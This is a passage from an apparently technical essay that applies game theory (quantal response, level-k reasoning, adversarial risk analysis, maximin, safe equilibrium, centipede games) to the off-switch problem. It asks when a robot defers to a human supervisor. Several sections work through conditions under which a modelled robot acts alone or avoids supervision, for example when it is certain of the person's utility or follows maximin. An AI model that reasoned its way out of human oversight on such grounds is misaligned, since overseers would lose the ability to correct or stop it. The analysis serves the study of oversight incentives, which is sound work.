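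Goeree and colleagues analyse a standard game that illustrates this. Suppose two people both want to lead a project, and each can insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 6 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each yields with probability 0.25, which gives the other the same expected payoff from insisting as from yielding.

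Now suppose both players have a noise level of 2.5. If each expects the other to yield with probability 0.25, the two options are worth the same, so each yields with probability 0.5. But if each expects the other to yield with probability 0.5, insisting is worth 3 and yielding 1, so each yields with probability of only about 0.31. Repeating the calculation with each new probability brings the results closer together until they settle at about 0.39, where each player yields as often as the other expects.

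The prediction changes if only one of the colleagues is noisy. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) defines a quantal Nash equilibrium, in which one player is rational and the other follows a noisy rule. The project game has one such equilibrium in which the rational colleague always insists and the noisy one yields about 69 per cent of the time, and another in which the rational colleague always yields. A modeller who adds noise to a game must therefore decide whose choices are noisy as well as how noisy they are.

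In the original off-switch analysis, only the person's choices are noisy. The analysis needs no fixed point, because the person moves last and responds to V without predicting the robot. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the two-sided concept to games where players take turns. If the robot in the running example had the same noise level as the person, with β = 10, it would compare values of 3.3 for deferring, 2 for acting and 0 for switching off. It would defer only about 39 per cent of the time and act at once about 34 per cent of the time. Even with a perfectly rational person, it would act at once about 30 per cent of the time. The guarantee that a robot will accept supervision therefore requires both the robot and the person to choose reliably.

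McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a quantal response equilibrium always exists. With logistic errors, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes, and in almost all games this process singles out one Nash equilibrium even if there are several.

In quantal response equilibrium, players choose imperfectly but are still assumed to have exactly the right beliefs about how often the others will make each choice. That assumption is hard to justify in a first encounter with a new kind of AI system, for the same reason that Nash equilibrium is. The form of the errors also matters, because *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that a sufficiently flexible choice of errors can fit any behaviour.

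### Errors that are cheap for one player and costly for the other

In the off-switch game, the robot and the person have the same payoffs, so an error that greatly lowers the robot's payoff also greatly lowers the person's, and the logistic rule makes such errors rare. The rule doesn't protect Row in this way in the table with actions U and D, because a mistake that lowers Column's payoff by 1 can lower Row's by 110.

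Column plays L with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), whatever Row does. Row should play U only if this probability exceeds 108/110, which requires β to be below 1/ln(54), or about 0.25. The next table compares a rational Row with one as noisy as Column.

| β | Column plays L | Expected payoff of U minus D | Rational Row plays | Noisy Row plays U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.3% | +1.26 | U | 99.8% |
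| 0.25 | 98.2% | +0.02 | U | 52% |
| 0.30 | 96.6% | −1.79 | D | 0.3% |
| 1.00 | 73.1% | −27.6 | D | almost never |

Changing β from 0.2 to 0.3 reverses the prediction, even though Column still plays L more than 96 per cent of the time. Noise in Row's choices makes little difference except near the threshold, because Row would usually lose a lot by choosing wrongly.

The threshold depends on how much Column cares about the choice. If Column lost 10 rather than 1 by playing R, Row could safely play U at noise levels up to about 2.5. A safety argument that relies on errors being rare at high stakes therefore works only if the stakes are high for the player who might make the error. A supervisor who would suffer little from a disaster may be careless about preventing it.

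### Reasoning a limited number of steps

People may also depart from the standard assumption by choosing well but thinking only a few steps ahead. Level-k reasoning models this with a series of player types. A level-0 player does not reason about the others, and modellers usually assume it chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

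The usual illustration is the game of guessing two thirds of the average. Level-0 players choose at random between 0 and 100 and average 50. In a large group, a level-1 player therefore guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. A player who reasons a fixed number of steps never reaches 0. Experiments suggest that most people reason no more than three steps.

In a cognitive hierarchy, players think the others are a mixture of all lower levels. If a level-2 player believes that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1, the expected average is 41.7 and the best number is 27.8 instead of 22.2. This player still underestimates anyone who reasons as far as they do, but allows for some who do not reason at all.

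The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can make different predictions in the U/D table. A level-0 Column plays L and R equally often, so U has an expected payoff of −45 and a level-1 Row plays D. A level-1 Column plays L, which is better whatever Row does. In the level-k model, a level-2 Row is certain that Column will play L, so it plays U, as do Rows at every higher level. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 Row plays U only if it thinks that fewer than about 3.6 per cent of Columns are at level 0.

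The off-switch game is much less sensitive. If a level-0 person presses the switch at random, deferring is worth 1, so a level-1 robot acts at once. A level-1 person chooses correctly, because they know V and have no later move to predict, so a level-2 robot defers. If the robot instead believes that a share f of people choose at random and the rest choose correctly, deferring is worth 6 − 5f, which is more than the 2 it gets from acting at once if f is below 80 per cent.

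Quantal response equilibrium and level-k reasoning relax different parts of the standard assumption. In quantal response equilibrium, players make errors but have correct beliefs about one another. In level-k reasoning, players above level 0 respond perfectly to beliefs that are usually wrong. The modeller must also choose what level 0 does. For example, if a level-0 Column always played L, a level-1 Row would play U.

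### A person who tells the robot what they prefer

So far, the person can inform the robot only by allowing the action or stopping it. In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the person first sends a message from which the robot can learn. The game has four steps:

1. Chance draws the person's utility function, which gives a value to every option, and the random errors the person will make.
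2. The person sends the robot a list of preferences between pairs of options.
3. The robot updates its belief about the utility function. It then implements a new option, keeps the status quo, or defers.
4. If the robot defers, the person compares the new option with the status quo and picks one.

In their example, the person wants a good risotto, and the options differ in the amount of butter. The person might report preferring 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 units to 5. The robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar amounts of butter tend to have similar values. It therefore also learns something about 6 and 4 from the preference for 6.5 over 3.5.

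From error-free comparisons, the robot can learn the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. It needs those differences to decide whether to defer, so it must rely partly on its initial belief, or prior.

In the main version, the person's errors come from normally distributed (Gaussian) noise in the value of each option. V now stands for the value of the new option minus that of the status quo. After reading the message, the robot's belief about V has mean μ and variance v. Compared with keeping the status quo, deferring is worth

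μ × Φ(μ/k) + (v/k) × φ(μ/k), where k = √(v + τ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 96, deferring is worth 5.0 without noise and 3.8 when τ is 10. The value of deferring falls to 2, the value of implementing the new option at once, when τ reaches about 39.

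Benavoli and colleagues summarise the robot's best choice in a proposition with four cases.

| | Robot certain of the person's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational person** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Noisy person** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least that of both alternatives |

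If the person's choices are noisy, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone isn't sufficient. This agrees with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The new part is that the robot's uncertainty is what remains after it has learned from the person's stated preferences. A longer message can therefore weaken the robot's incentive to defer by leaving it less uncertain.

### A person who cannot tell two options apart

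Benavoli and colleagues also study a deterministic error. The person names the better option only if the difference in value exceeds a fixed limit, and otherwise reports that they cannot tell the options apart. Deferring then gives a pair of possible payoffs, one for each option, each including a small penalty for the person's imprecision. The robot defers only if the worse payoff is at least as good as the best alternative under a strict criterion, or if the better payoff is under a lenient one.

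The four cases come out as before, except when the robot is certain of the person's utility. That robot now has no reason to avoid deferring if the options differ by more than the limit, because the person is then sure to choose correctly. In the running example, a limit of 5 leaves the value of deferring at 6. With a limit of 12, the person can't distinguish either good or bad actions from stopping. Deferring is then worth the average of 2 (for acting) and 0 (for stopping), less the penalty, so the robot acts at once. The value of deferring falls gradually with Gaussian noise, but here it drops abruptly when the limit reaches 10.

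The penalty matters because without it, deferring would tie with acting in the last example under the lenient criterion. It is unclear what happens to the robot when the person can't tell, since in practice the switch is either on or off.

Systems that learn from human preferences usually require an answer even when people cannot compare the options. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues show that this can make a rational person look noisy. Suppose a proposal is better than the status quo by 10 on speed and worse by 10 on safety. The weight the person gives speed averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between decisions, so they will approve the proposal about 84 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes a single fixed utility will treat the other 16 per cent as errors, and if it is certain of that utility, it will avoid supervision.

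One remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable. No alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person on every value that the person cares about. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because acting at once may also meet it.

### Costly and misleading messages

The results so far assume that communication has no cost. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a cost that rises with the length of the message, plus an extra cost if the robot defers and needs another answer. Only the extra cost affects the robot's decision, because the cost of the original message is the same whatever the robot does. A robot that is certain of the person's utility now never defers, even to a rational person, because deferring would add the cost of an answer it already knows.

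An uncertain robot defers only if it expects to gain more than it loses by asking. In the running example, deferring to a rational person gains 4 over acting at once, so the robot will ask if the loss is less than 4. At a noise level of β = 10 the gain is only 1.3, so a much smaller loss is enough to make the robot act alone. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the robot for asking. But asking takes up a supervisor's time, and a robot that ignores this may ask too often.

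Benavoli and colleagues also find that the person has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same outcome. Random noise creates an exception. Suppose the new option is better, but the person knows they will mistakenly prefer the status quo if asked. The person might then do better by sending a misleading message that changes what the robot does. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best over repeated interactions, but leave the proof to future work and assume honest messages.

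### A robot that ignores its own uncertainty

The robot must also turn the person's message into a belief, which can require a lot of computation. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to test how much a shortcut would matter. Each simulation drew a utility function at random and generated 30 noisy preferences from it. Robots using four methods then learned from these preferences and chose whether to implement a new option, keep the status quo or defer.

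One method kept only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network gives a single prediction. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy. The robot using the single estimate never deferred, while the robots using the other three methods made broadly similar decisions.

The first result follows from the proposition, because a robot with a single estimate behaves as if it were certain, and a certain robot does not defer to a noisy person. The single-estimate robot had seen the same 30 preferences as the others, so its confidence came from how it calculated, not from better evidence. The simulation's more informative finding is that a rough representation of uncertainty leads to nearly the same decisions as a more accurate one.

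The simulation used no human data, and its preferences came from the same kind of model that the robots used to interpret them. In the signalling game, the prior and the noise level are common knowledge. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a commonly known prior is unlikely in real applications. Assuming a known noise level raises the same problem, and in the original off-switch analysis the robot also has the correct β.

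Either underestimating or overestimating β can lower the robot's payoff. Suppose the robot in the running example believes that β is 10 when it is really 50. It defers and expects 3.3, but the true value of deferring is 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by acting. If it believes that β is 50 when it is really 10, it acts alone and gets 1.3 less than it would have by deferring to the supervisor.

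## Dropping the assumption: forecasting the counterpart or preparing for the worst

Modellers who allow for noisy or limited choice still assume a particular account of how people choose. A player can avoid that assumption by treating the counterpart's behaviour as an uncertain fact, like tomorrow's weather, and forecasting it from the available evidence. A more cautious player can instead look for an action with a tolerable outcome whatever the counterpart does.

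### Probabilities in place of equilibrium

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982), part of a *Management Science* exchange with Harsanyi about forecasting, argues that a player's main uncertainty is what the others will do, and that the player should assign probabilities to the others' moves and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. As *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarises the argument, no standard of rationality dictates what those probabilities should be. Whether the other players are rational, and whether they think the player is, are empirical questions. Rational players who follow this advice need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

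In the table with actions U and D, Row would need only the probability that Column plays L. Row plays U if that probability exceeds 0.982, and does not have to decide whether Column might slip, misread the table or hold a grudge.

On this view, some standard distinctions in game theory are no longer important. A player forecasts and then maximises in the same way whether there are two players or ten, and whether or not their interests are opposed. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more, because repeated play gives the player evidence to forecast from.

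*Bayesian Thought in Early Modern Detective Stories* (Kadane, 2009) illustrates the idea with a game from Edgar Allan Poe. One boy hides some marbles in his hand and another guesses whether the number is odd or even, winning a marble if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. The guesser's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which wins nothing on average. Poe's schoolboy instead judges how cunning his opponent is, and he wins all the marbles in the school. A simpleton who has just held an even number will switch to odd, while a slightly cleverer boy will expect a guess of odd and stay with even. A guesser who predicted his opponent's choice 70 per cent of the time would win an average of 0.4 marbles per round.

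### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Game theory's solution concepts describe how rational players act when they expect one another to be rational. Harsanyi argues that rejecting these concepts means "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He adds that even when players doubt one another's rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

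A forecaster can accept much of this, because evidence that someone is rational is evidence about what they will do. In the game between Ann and Bob, it rules out r. The disagreement is about the remaining actions, l and c, because Ann cannot infer how likely each is from common knowledge of rationality. *Equilibrium, common knowledge, and optimal sequential decisions* (Kadane, Seidenfeld and Bicchieri, 2011) reports that Harsanyi and Selten later argued that common knowledge of rationality should lead players to an equilibrium selected by further criteria. In Kadane and Larkey's view, Ann would have to look at how people like Bob behave.

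Kadane and Larkey published a short reply, and Harsanyi a rejoinder. Kadane later returned to the most obvious difficulty, where the probabilities come from, in *Elicitation for games*, written with two philosophers. Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011) maintain that a player can assign these probabilities in the same way as for any other uncertain event. In practice, this usually means asking which bets the player would accept. They allow for the possibility that the event may depend on the player's own action. For example, a supervisor might become less careful if a robot asks for approval too often.

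Two notes in the same journal addressed the dispute in 1983. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reconsidered the issues in light of some empirical results. Rothkopf, in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, approached the dispute from bidding theory and proposed two models of partly rational competitors. In *Decision Analysis* (2007), Rothkopf argued more firmly that decision theory is better than game theory for bidders in standard sealed-bid auctions and competes well with it even for designing those auctions.

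Another objection, which Banks quotes in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* from Myerson's 1991 textbook, is that the forecast may be circular. To predict the others, a player imagines being in their position. But the others' choices depend on what they predict the player will do, so the player needs to know what an intelligent person would expect the player to do, which was the original problem. Myerson concludes that the player must give up forecasting and solve everyone's problem at once. The objection applies fully when both sides choose at the same time, but not to the off-switch game, where the person moves last and does not need to predict the robot.

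### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for constructing the forecast that Kadane and Larkey call for. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it from the side of a single player, the analyst, who proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Describe the opponent's decision, including the available actions, the opponent's aims and what the opponent knows.
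2. Put probability distributions on everything in this description that is uncertain.
3. Draw one set of values from these distributions, work out what such an opponent would do, and repeat many times.
4. Use the share of draws that lead to each action as its probability, and choose the best response.

If the opponent is also trying to predict the analyst, the second step requires a model of the opponent's model of the analyst, and so on. Banks and colleagues stop Myerson's regress at the level where the analyst has no more information, and assume a distribution there that favours no action. This makes the calculation possible, but the answer may depend on the level at which the analyst stops.

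Their main example is an auction in which Daphne and Apollo submit sealed bids for a rare book. Daphne may be unsure of the book's condition, its value to Apollo, and how Apollo decides what to bid. Banks and colleagues call the last of these concept uncertainty. Apollo might compute an equilibrium or simply bid a fraction of what the book is worth to him.

Suppose Daphne thinks that Apollo does not expect her to reason strategically, and that he puts his chance of winning with a bid of *a* dollars at (*a*/200)⁹. If the book is worth *A* dollars to him, he maximises (*A* − *a*)(*a*/200)⁹ by bidding 90 per cent of *A*. Daphne doesn't know *A*, so she gives it a triangular distribution from $140 to $200 with its peak at $170. Her forecast of Apollo's bid is then a triangular distribution from $126 to $180 with its peak at $153. If the book is worth $175 to her, her best bid is about $156, for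 an expected profit of about $11.50. Banks and colleagues give the best bid as $161.67, but its expected profit is only about $10.26.

The analyst can also combine several models of how the opponent thinks. In the off-switch game, suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the person always choosing correctly, 0.2 to the person following the logistic rule with β = 10, and 0.1 to the person approving everything. Deferring is worth 6, 3.3 and 2 in these cases, so its expected value is about 5.1. The robot should defer, even though it is uncertain whether the person is rational.

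*Insider threat modeling* (2019) credits adversarial risk analysis with needing fewer probability distributions than Bayesian game theory. In a basic simultaneous game with n players, it needs n − 1 distributions instead of n(n − 1), so a five-player game takes 4 instead of 20. That comparison understates the work, because each forecast may rest on many further judgements about the opponent's aims and beliefs. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that every version of the method takes significant effort.

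They also show that the results can coincide with Harsanyi's. If the attacker sees the defender's move before choosing and maximises expected utility, the defender averages over the attacker's possible types under both methods. The results can differ in simultaneous games. The off-switch game is sequential, so the choice of method matters little there unless the robot considers people who do not maximise anything.

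### A forecast must depend on what the action is worth

Game diagrams usually mark a player's decision and a chance event with different symbols. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) explains that when one player analyses the game alone, the opponent's decision becomes a chance event. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that treating a supervisor's decision as a chance event can remove a robot's reason to accept supervision.

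The argument concerns a robot that models the person as an ordinary part of the environment and assumes the person will allow an action with fixed probability p, regardless of its value V. The expected value of deferring is then p times the average of V, which can match but never exceed the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. The robot therefore has no incentive to preserve its off switch, because whether it is switched off does not depend on whether the action is good.

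An accurate forecast of how often the person approves is not enough to decide whether to defer. In the running example, a rational person approves the action 60 per cent of the time, because that is how often it is good. A person who ignores the proposal and approves at random with probability 0.6 has the same approval rate. Deferring is worth 6 with the rational person and 1.2 with the random one, compared with 2 for acting alone.

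The robot needs the probability of approval for each possible value of V. In general, the value of deferring is

(probability of approval) × (average of V) + (covariance of approval and V).

The covariance measures how much more likely the person is to approve when V is high. It is 4.8 for the rational person and 0 for the random one. When the action is worthwhile on average, the robot should defer only if the covariance exceeds the product of V's average and the probability that the person stops the action. For the rational person, this threshold is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

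The covariance can be large enough even if the person is not rational, but the robot needs some reason to believe that it is. Besides a record of approvals, the robot needs cases in which it later learned from another source whether the action was good. If it judges the action by whether the person approved, it assumes the connection between approval and good actions that it is trying to establish.

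### When the counterpart adapts

Banks and colleagues describe a simple way to forecast from past behaviour. The analyst starts with an imaginary count for each action, adds the number of times the opponent has taken it, and divides by the total for all actions. If Row in the U/D table starts with imaginary counts of one L and one R, and Column then plays L every time, the predicted probability of L after n rounds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Row switches to U once this probability exceeds 108/110, which first happens when n is 54, so Row plays D for the first 54 rounds.

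The calculation treats Column's past choices as draws from a fixed distribution. If Column has a hidden reason to harm Row, it can play L for 54 rounds while Row has nothing at risk, then play R as soon as Row relies on it, so the long record gives Row no protection. Row gets −100 instead of the 8 it would have received from D, and would need another 54 successful rounds of U to make up the difference.

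Poe's schoolboy faces the same danger. An opponent who works out how he guesses can choose the opposite each time, and the schoolboy then loses a marble every round instead of winning an average of 0.4. A boy who guesses at random breaks even on average, and no opponent can exploit him. A better forecast could allow for the opponent adapting, but it would then need a model of how the opponent learns, which brings back the problem of reasoning about reasoning.

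### Maximin

A player who wants a guarantee can choose a maximin strategy, which makes the expected payoff as high as possible when the counterpart responds in the most damaging way. In the U/D table, D always yields 8, while U could yield −100. Mixing in any amount of U lowers the worst-case payoff, so the maximin strategy is D. If Column plays L, Row gets 2 less from D than it would have from U.

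If two players have directly opposed interests, maximin and Nash equilibrium strategies are the same. Guessing at random in Poe's game is an example. In other games, maximin assumes that the counterpart would hurt itself to hurt the player.

In the off-switch game, maximin leads the robot to avoid supervision, which may be surprising for such a cautious rule. Suppose the robot keeps its probabilities for V but assumes nothing about the person. In the worst case, the person stops the good action and allows the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4. Acting at once is worth 2 whatever the person would do, so the robot acts alone. If it also assumes the worst about V, it switches itself off. Neither version has a positive reason to defer, because a maximin guarantee must hold for every possible supervisor, and supervision always gives the person an opportunity to make things worse.

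### Safe equilibrium

In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a compromise that assumes the counterpart is rational with a stated probability 1 − ε and otherwise does whatever is worst for the player. In an ε-safe equilibrium, the player's strategy is a best response to this mixture, and the rational part of the counterpart's strategy is a best response to the player. The definition also allows the player to be irrational with some probability, but a player choosing a strategy would normally set that probability to zero.

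Ganzfried uses "irrational" broadly, to include a counterpart that merely assesses the payoffs differently or follows a different Nash equilibrium of the same game. The model assumes the worst case for anything the player cannot predict.

In the U/D table, Row tolerates an ε of just under 0.02. In the off-switch game, the worst-case person behaves like the anti-rational person of Wängberg and colleagues, so the robot defers if ε is below 0.4. Assuming an anti-rational person is implausible as a description of someone making mistakes, but easier to defend as a precaution.

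Ganzfried suggests choosing ε from prior beliefs or knowledge of the field, and perhaps setting it higher in areas such as driving and national security, where lives are at risk. But the payoffs already account for the loss of life, so raising ε for that reason adds caution beyond what the player's beliefs about the counterpart warrant.

One of Ganzfried's examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9, while the maximin strategy is always to swerve. The Nash strategy remains part of a safe equilibrium as long as ε is at most 0.1, and above that the player always swerves.

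The switch comes at 0.1 because a player is willing to mix only if the other driver goes straight exactly 10 per cent of the time. If the other driver is irrational with probability 0.05, they must go straight less often when rational to keep the total at 10 per cent. A real driver has no particular reason to make this adjustment. If they still went straight 10 per cent of the time when rational, the total would be 14.5 per cent, and the player should swerve.

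The same issue arises in Ganzfried's security game, in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The worst-case payoffs in the last column follow from the game's payoffs.

| Probability that the attacker is irrational | Probability of defending each target | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.314 (Nash) | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
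| above 0.569 (maximin) | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The defender's expected payoff in the Nash equilibrium is −0.96, the same amount the maximin strategy guarantees. A defender who doubts the attacker's rationality could therefore use maximin from the start and lose nothing relative to the equilibrium. Ganzfried describes maximin as far too conservative, which fits the U/D table better than this game.

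In general, computing a safe equilibrium is also at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took under a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

### Between a forecast and a guarantee

Safe equilibrium still requires a value for ε. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium*, Rothe (2009) objects that standard expected utility theory similarly requires a player to hold a specific belief about how an irrational opponent will behave. Rothe instead uses beliefs that need not add up to 1. A very cautious player treats the unassigned weight as belonging to the worst outcome.

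Suppose Row gives L a weight of 0.975 and R a weight of 0.005, and doesn't know how to divide the remaining 0.02 between them. If Row splits it evenly, the probability of L is 0.985 and U is worth 8.35, more than the 8 from D, so Row plays U. If Row assigns it all to R, U is worth 7.25 and Row plays D. Row's choice depends on Row's attitude to ignorance as well as on the evidence.

In *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in extensive games*, Rothe considers games with several moves and treats any departure from rational play as evidence of irrationality. Players reason as in an equilibrium until someone departs from it, then switch to maximin. This rule could be severe for a robot under repeated supervision, because one visible mistake by the supervisor would make the robot prepare for the worst possible supervisor. In the off-switch game, such a robot stops deferring.

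A player who does have a forecast can guard against an opponent who adapts. Ganzfried describes an earlier method, restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the forecast with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the player. In Poe's game, suppose the forecast says an opponent will hold an even number 70 per cent of the time. If p is 0.9, the opponent holds an even number at least 63 per cent of the time, even if they always choose odd when not following the forecast. Guessing even then wins at least 0.26 marbles per round on average. If p is below about 0.71, the opponent can cancel the pattern, and the schoolboy should guess at random. Ganzfried reports that, for some values of p, this method makes a player much less exploitable while giving up only a little of the gain from the forecast. The idea extends to games with more players or partly shared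 interests if a forecast replaces the worst-case part of a safe equilibrium.

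## Is a game with a non-rational player a contradiction?

The mathematics of games permits players who may fail to choose what is best for them, such as random supervisors, level-0 players and Ganzfried's irrational counterparts. Even the theory of rational players has to include players' beliefs about irrational moves. Wängberg and colleagues instead regard rationality as an axiom of game theory, which would exclude irrational players. On that view, the only legitimate way to model an irrational person is as a rational one with other payoffs, whatever the drawbacks.

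### Rationality as an event

A type space, the kind of model that grew out of Harsanyi's work, describes a set of possible states. Each state specifies every player's action and type, and a player's type determines their beliefs about the others' actions and types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a player rational at a state if their action there is a best response to their beliefs there. Rationality is therefore an event that occurs at some states and not others, and players can assign it a probability.

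Two states are enough for an example. In the table with actions U and D, Column always gets 10 from L and 9 from R. Suppose Row cannot tell which of these states is the real one:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row's action | D | D |
| Column's action | L | R |
| Row's probability for the state | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Is Row rational? | yes | yes |
| Is Column rational? | yes | no |

Row is rational at both states, because D yields 8 and U has an expected payoff of only 6.7. Column is irrational at state 2, where R yields 9 and L would have yielded 10. Column's payoffs are the same at both states, and the model contains no contradiction.

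The off-switch game works the same way. Suppose the person chooses correctly in one state and approves everything in the other, and the robot assigns these states probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, so a rational robot defers. In the second state, the person approves an action that is worth −10 to them. The model represents this as a bad choice, without a second set of payoffs. The assumption that Wängberg and colleagues call an axiom is therefore only a convention of Bayesian games.

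A type space records that Column might play R but does not explain why, and the 3 per cent has to come from outside the model. Players in a type space also know their own actions and beliefs, so the model fits a person who knowingly makes a poor choice better than one who presses the wrong button without noticing.

### What goes wrong when rationality is an axiom

Treating rationality as an axiom can itself produce a contradiction. Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* discusses an example by the economist Giacomo Bonanno, in which an agent has to choose between $100 and $0. If it is an axiom that the agent never chooses an option when another is sure to pay more, it follows that the agent does not choose $0.

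In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Because the axiom rules out choosing nothing, the statement "if the agent chooses nothing, the agent receives at least $1,000" is true. Choosing nothing is therefore sure to pay more than choosing the $100, so the same axiom rules out the $100 too. This is a contradiction, because the agent has to choose one of the two.

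Dekel and Gul say the contradiction comes from keeping the rationality axiom in force while considering what would happen if the agent broke it. They recommend using rationality to test choices instead of assuming it throughout. Bonanno proposes banning any reasoning about an agent's best choice that relies on that agent's rationality. Either way, the model has to allow for the irrational choice in order to explain why a rational agent avoids it.

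Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, raises a different doubt about common knowledge of rationality, concluding that it is incoherent in games such as matching pennies. A meteorologist can forecast rain in Norwich from climate records and a theory of weather. A player who knows only that the other player is rational has no comparable evidence, and trying to reason out the other's choice leads into the regress that Myerson described. Sugden's conclusion is too strong if it means that the assumption is logically inconsistent, because theorists can construct type spaces that satisfy it. But these models stipulate the players' beliefs, and Sugden is right that they do not explain how a player could arrive at them. Kadane and Larkey's forecasters avoid this difficulty by looking at how people behave.

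### A game in which passing pays

The difficulty is greater when players move in turn and can see the others' earlier moves. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the best-known example, the centipede game, in 1981. In the version below, Ann and Bob alternate, and on each turn a player can either take, which ends the game, or pass.

| Decision | Player | Ann's payoff if the player takes | Bob's payoff if the player takes |
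|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Ann | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Bob | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | | 6.40 | 1.60 |

The standard solution uses backward induction, which starts at the end of the game. At decision 4, Bob gets 3.20 by taking and 1.60 by passing, so he takes. Ann foresees this at decision 3 and takes 1.60 instead of getting 0.80. Bob therefore takes 0.80 at decision 2 instead of getting 0.40, and Ann takes 0.40 at decision 1 instead of getting 0.20. The game ends at once, although each player would get sixteen times as much if neither ever took.

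Each earlier decision requires another layer of knowledge. Bob's choice at decision 4 requires only that he is rational. To take at decision 3, Ann also has to know that he is rational, and at decision 2 Bob has to know that she knows it. Ann's choice at decision 1 adds one more layer.

### A pass refutes the argument against passing

Binmore questioned this reasoning in 1987, as did Pettit and Sugden in 1989. Suppose Ann passes at decision 1. According to the argument, a rational player with her knowledge would have taken, so Bob has to give up something he believed. Sugden points out that Bob could conclude that Ann is irrational, that she thinks he is, or that she thinks he doubts her rationality. The argument for taking at decision 2 relied on beliefs that Bob can no longer hold all at once.

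Bob's best choice now depends on the probability p that Ann will pass again. If he passes, he gets 3.20 if she passes again and 0.40 if she takes, so passing is better than taking 0.80 if p is more than one seventh. Ann faces the same threshold at decision 1. If she passes and Bob does too, she can take 1.60 at decision 3, so she should pass if she thinks the probability that Bob will pass is more than one seventh.

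For backward induction to be right, Ann must therefore be at least six-sevenths sure that Bob would not pass. If Bob would think her irrational, his choice depends on how he expects irrational people to behave. Sugden argues that assumptions about rational players alone provide no theory of irrational behaviour. Anyone who concludes from common belief in rationality that the game ends immediately has assumed such a theory without stating it.

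Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that passing can be rational even if the players share a common belief in rationality when the game starts. The players cannot maintain this belief under every possible course of play. Dekel and Gul report that the same problem arises in all but a rare class of games.

They also describe a related result by the economist Kaushik Basu. The last three decisions in the table illustrate it. Suppose a theory of rational play requires Bob to take at decision 2. If he passes, Ann concludes that he is irrational and cannot rule out that he will pass again at decision 4, which would give her 6.40. She might therefore pass, and Bob would get 3.20 instead of 0.80. A theory seems wrong if it forbids a move that could turn out so well. But if the theory permits the pass, Ann still thinks Bob is rational and takes at decision 3, so passing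 costs him 0.40. Basu concludes that no theory can satisfy all the requirements behind this argument, although each looks plausible.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann answered the critics with a theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). If rationality is common knowledge in a game where players move in turn and see all earlier moves, the outcome is the one that backward induction predicts. The theorem uses a demanding notion, substantive rationality, which requires players to choose rationally at every decision they could face, including those they know will never arise. Bob's plan for decision 2 must therefore be rational even though he knows Ann will take first.

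*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) gives another proof that requires rationality only at decisions the players actually reach, so it does not depend on what anyone would do after a surprising move. Suppose common knowledge of rationality allowed play to continue as far as decision 3 but no further. At decision 2, Bob would know that Ann was about to take, leaving him with 0.40, so he would take 0.80 instead and play would never reach decision 3. The same reasoning rules out any last decision except the first.

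Both theorems concern knowledge, which cannot be false. Aumann warns that it is not enough for players to assign probability 1 to one another's rationality, because something with probability zero can still happen. Dekel and Gul think that common certainty, in this probabilistic sense, is the most natural assumption. For games like this one, Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that common certainty of rationality at the start permits every plan that survives a two-stage elimination:

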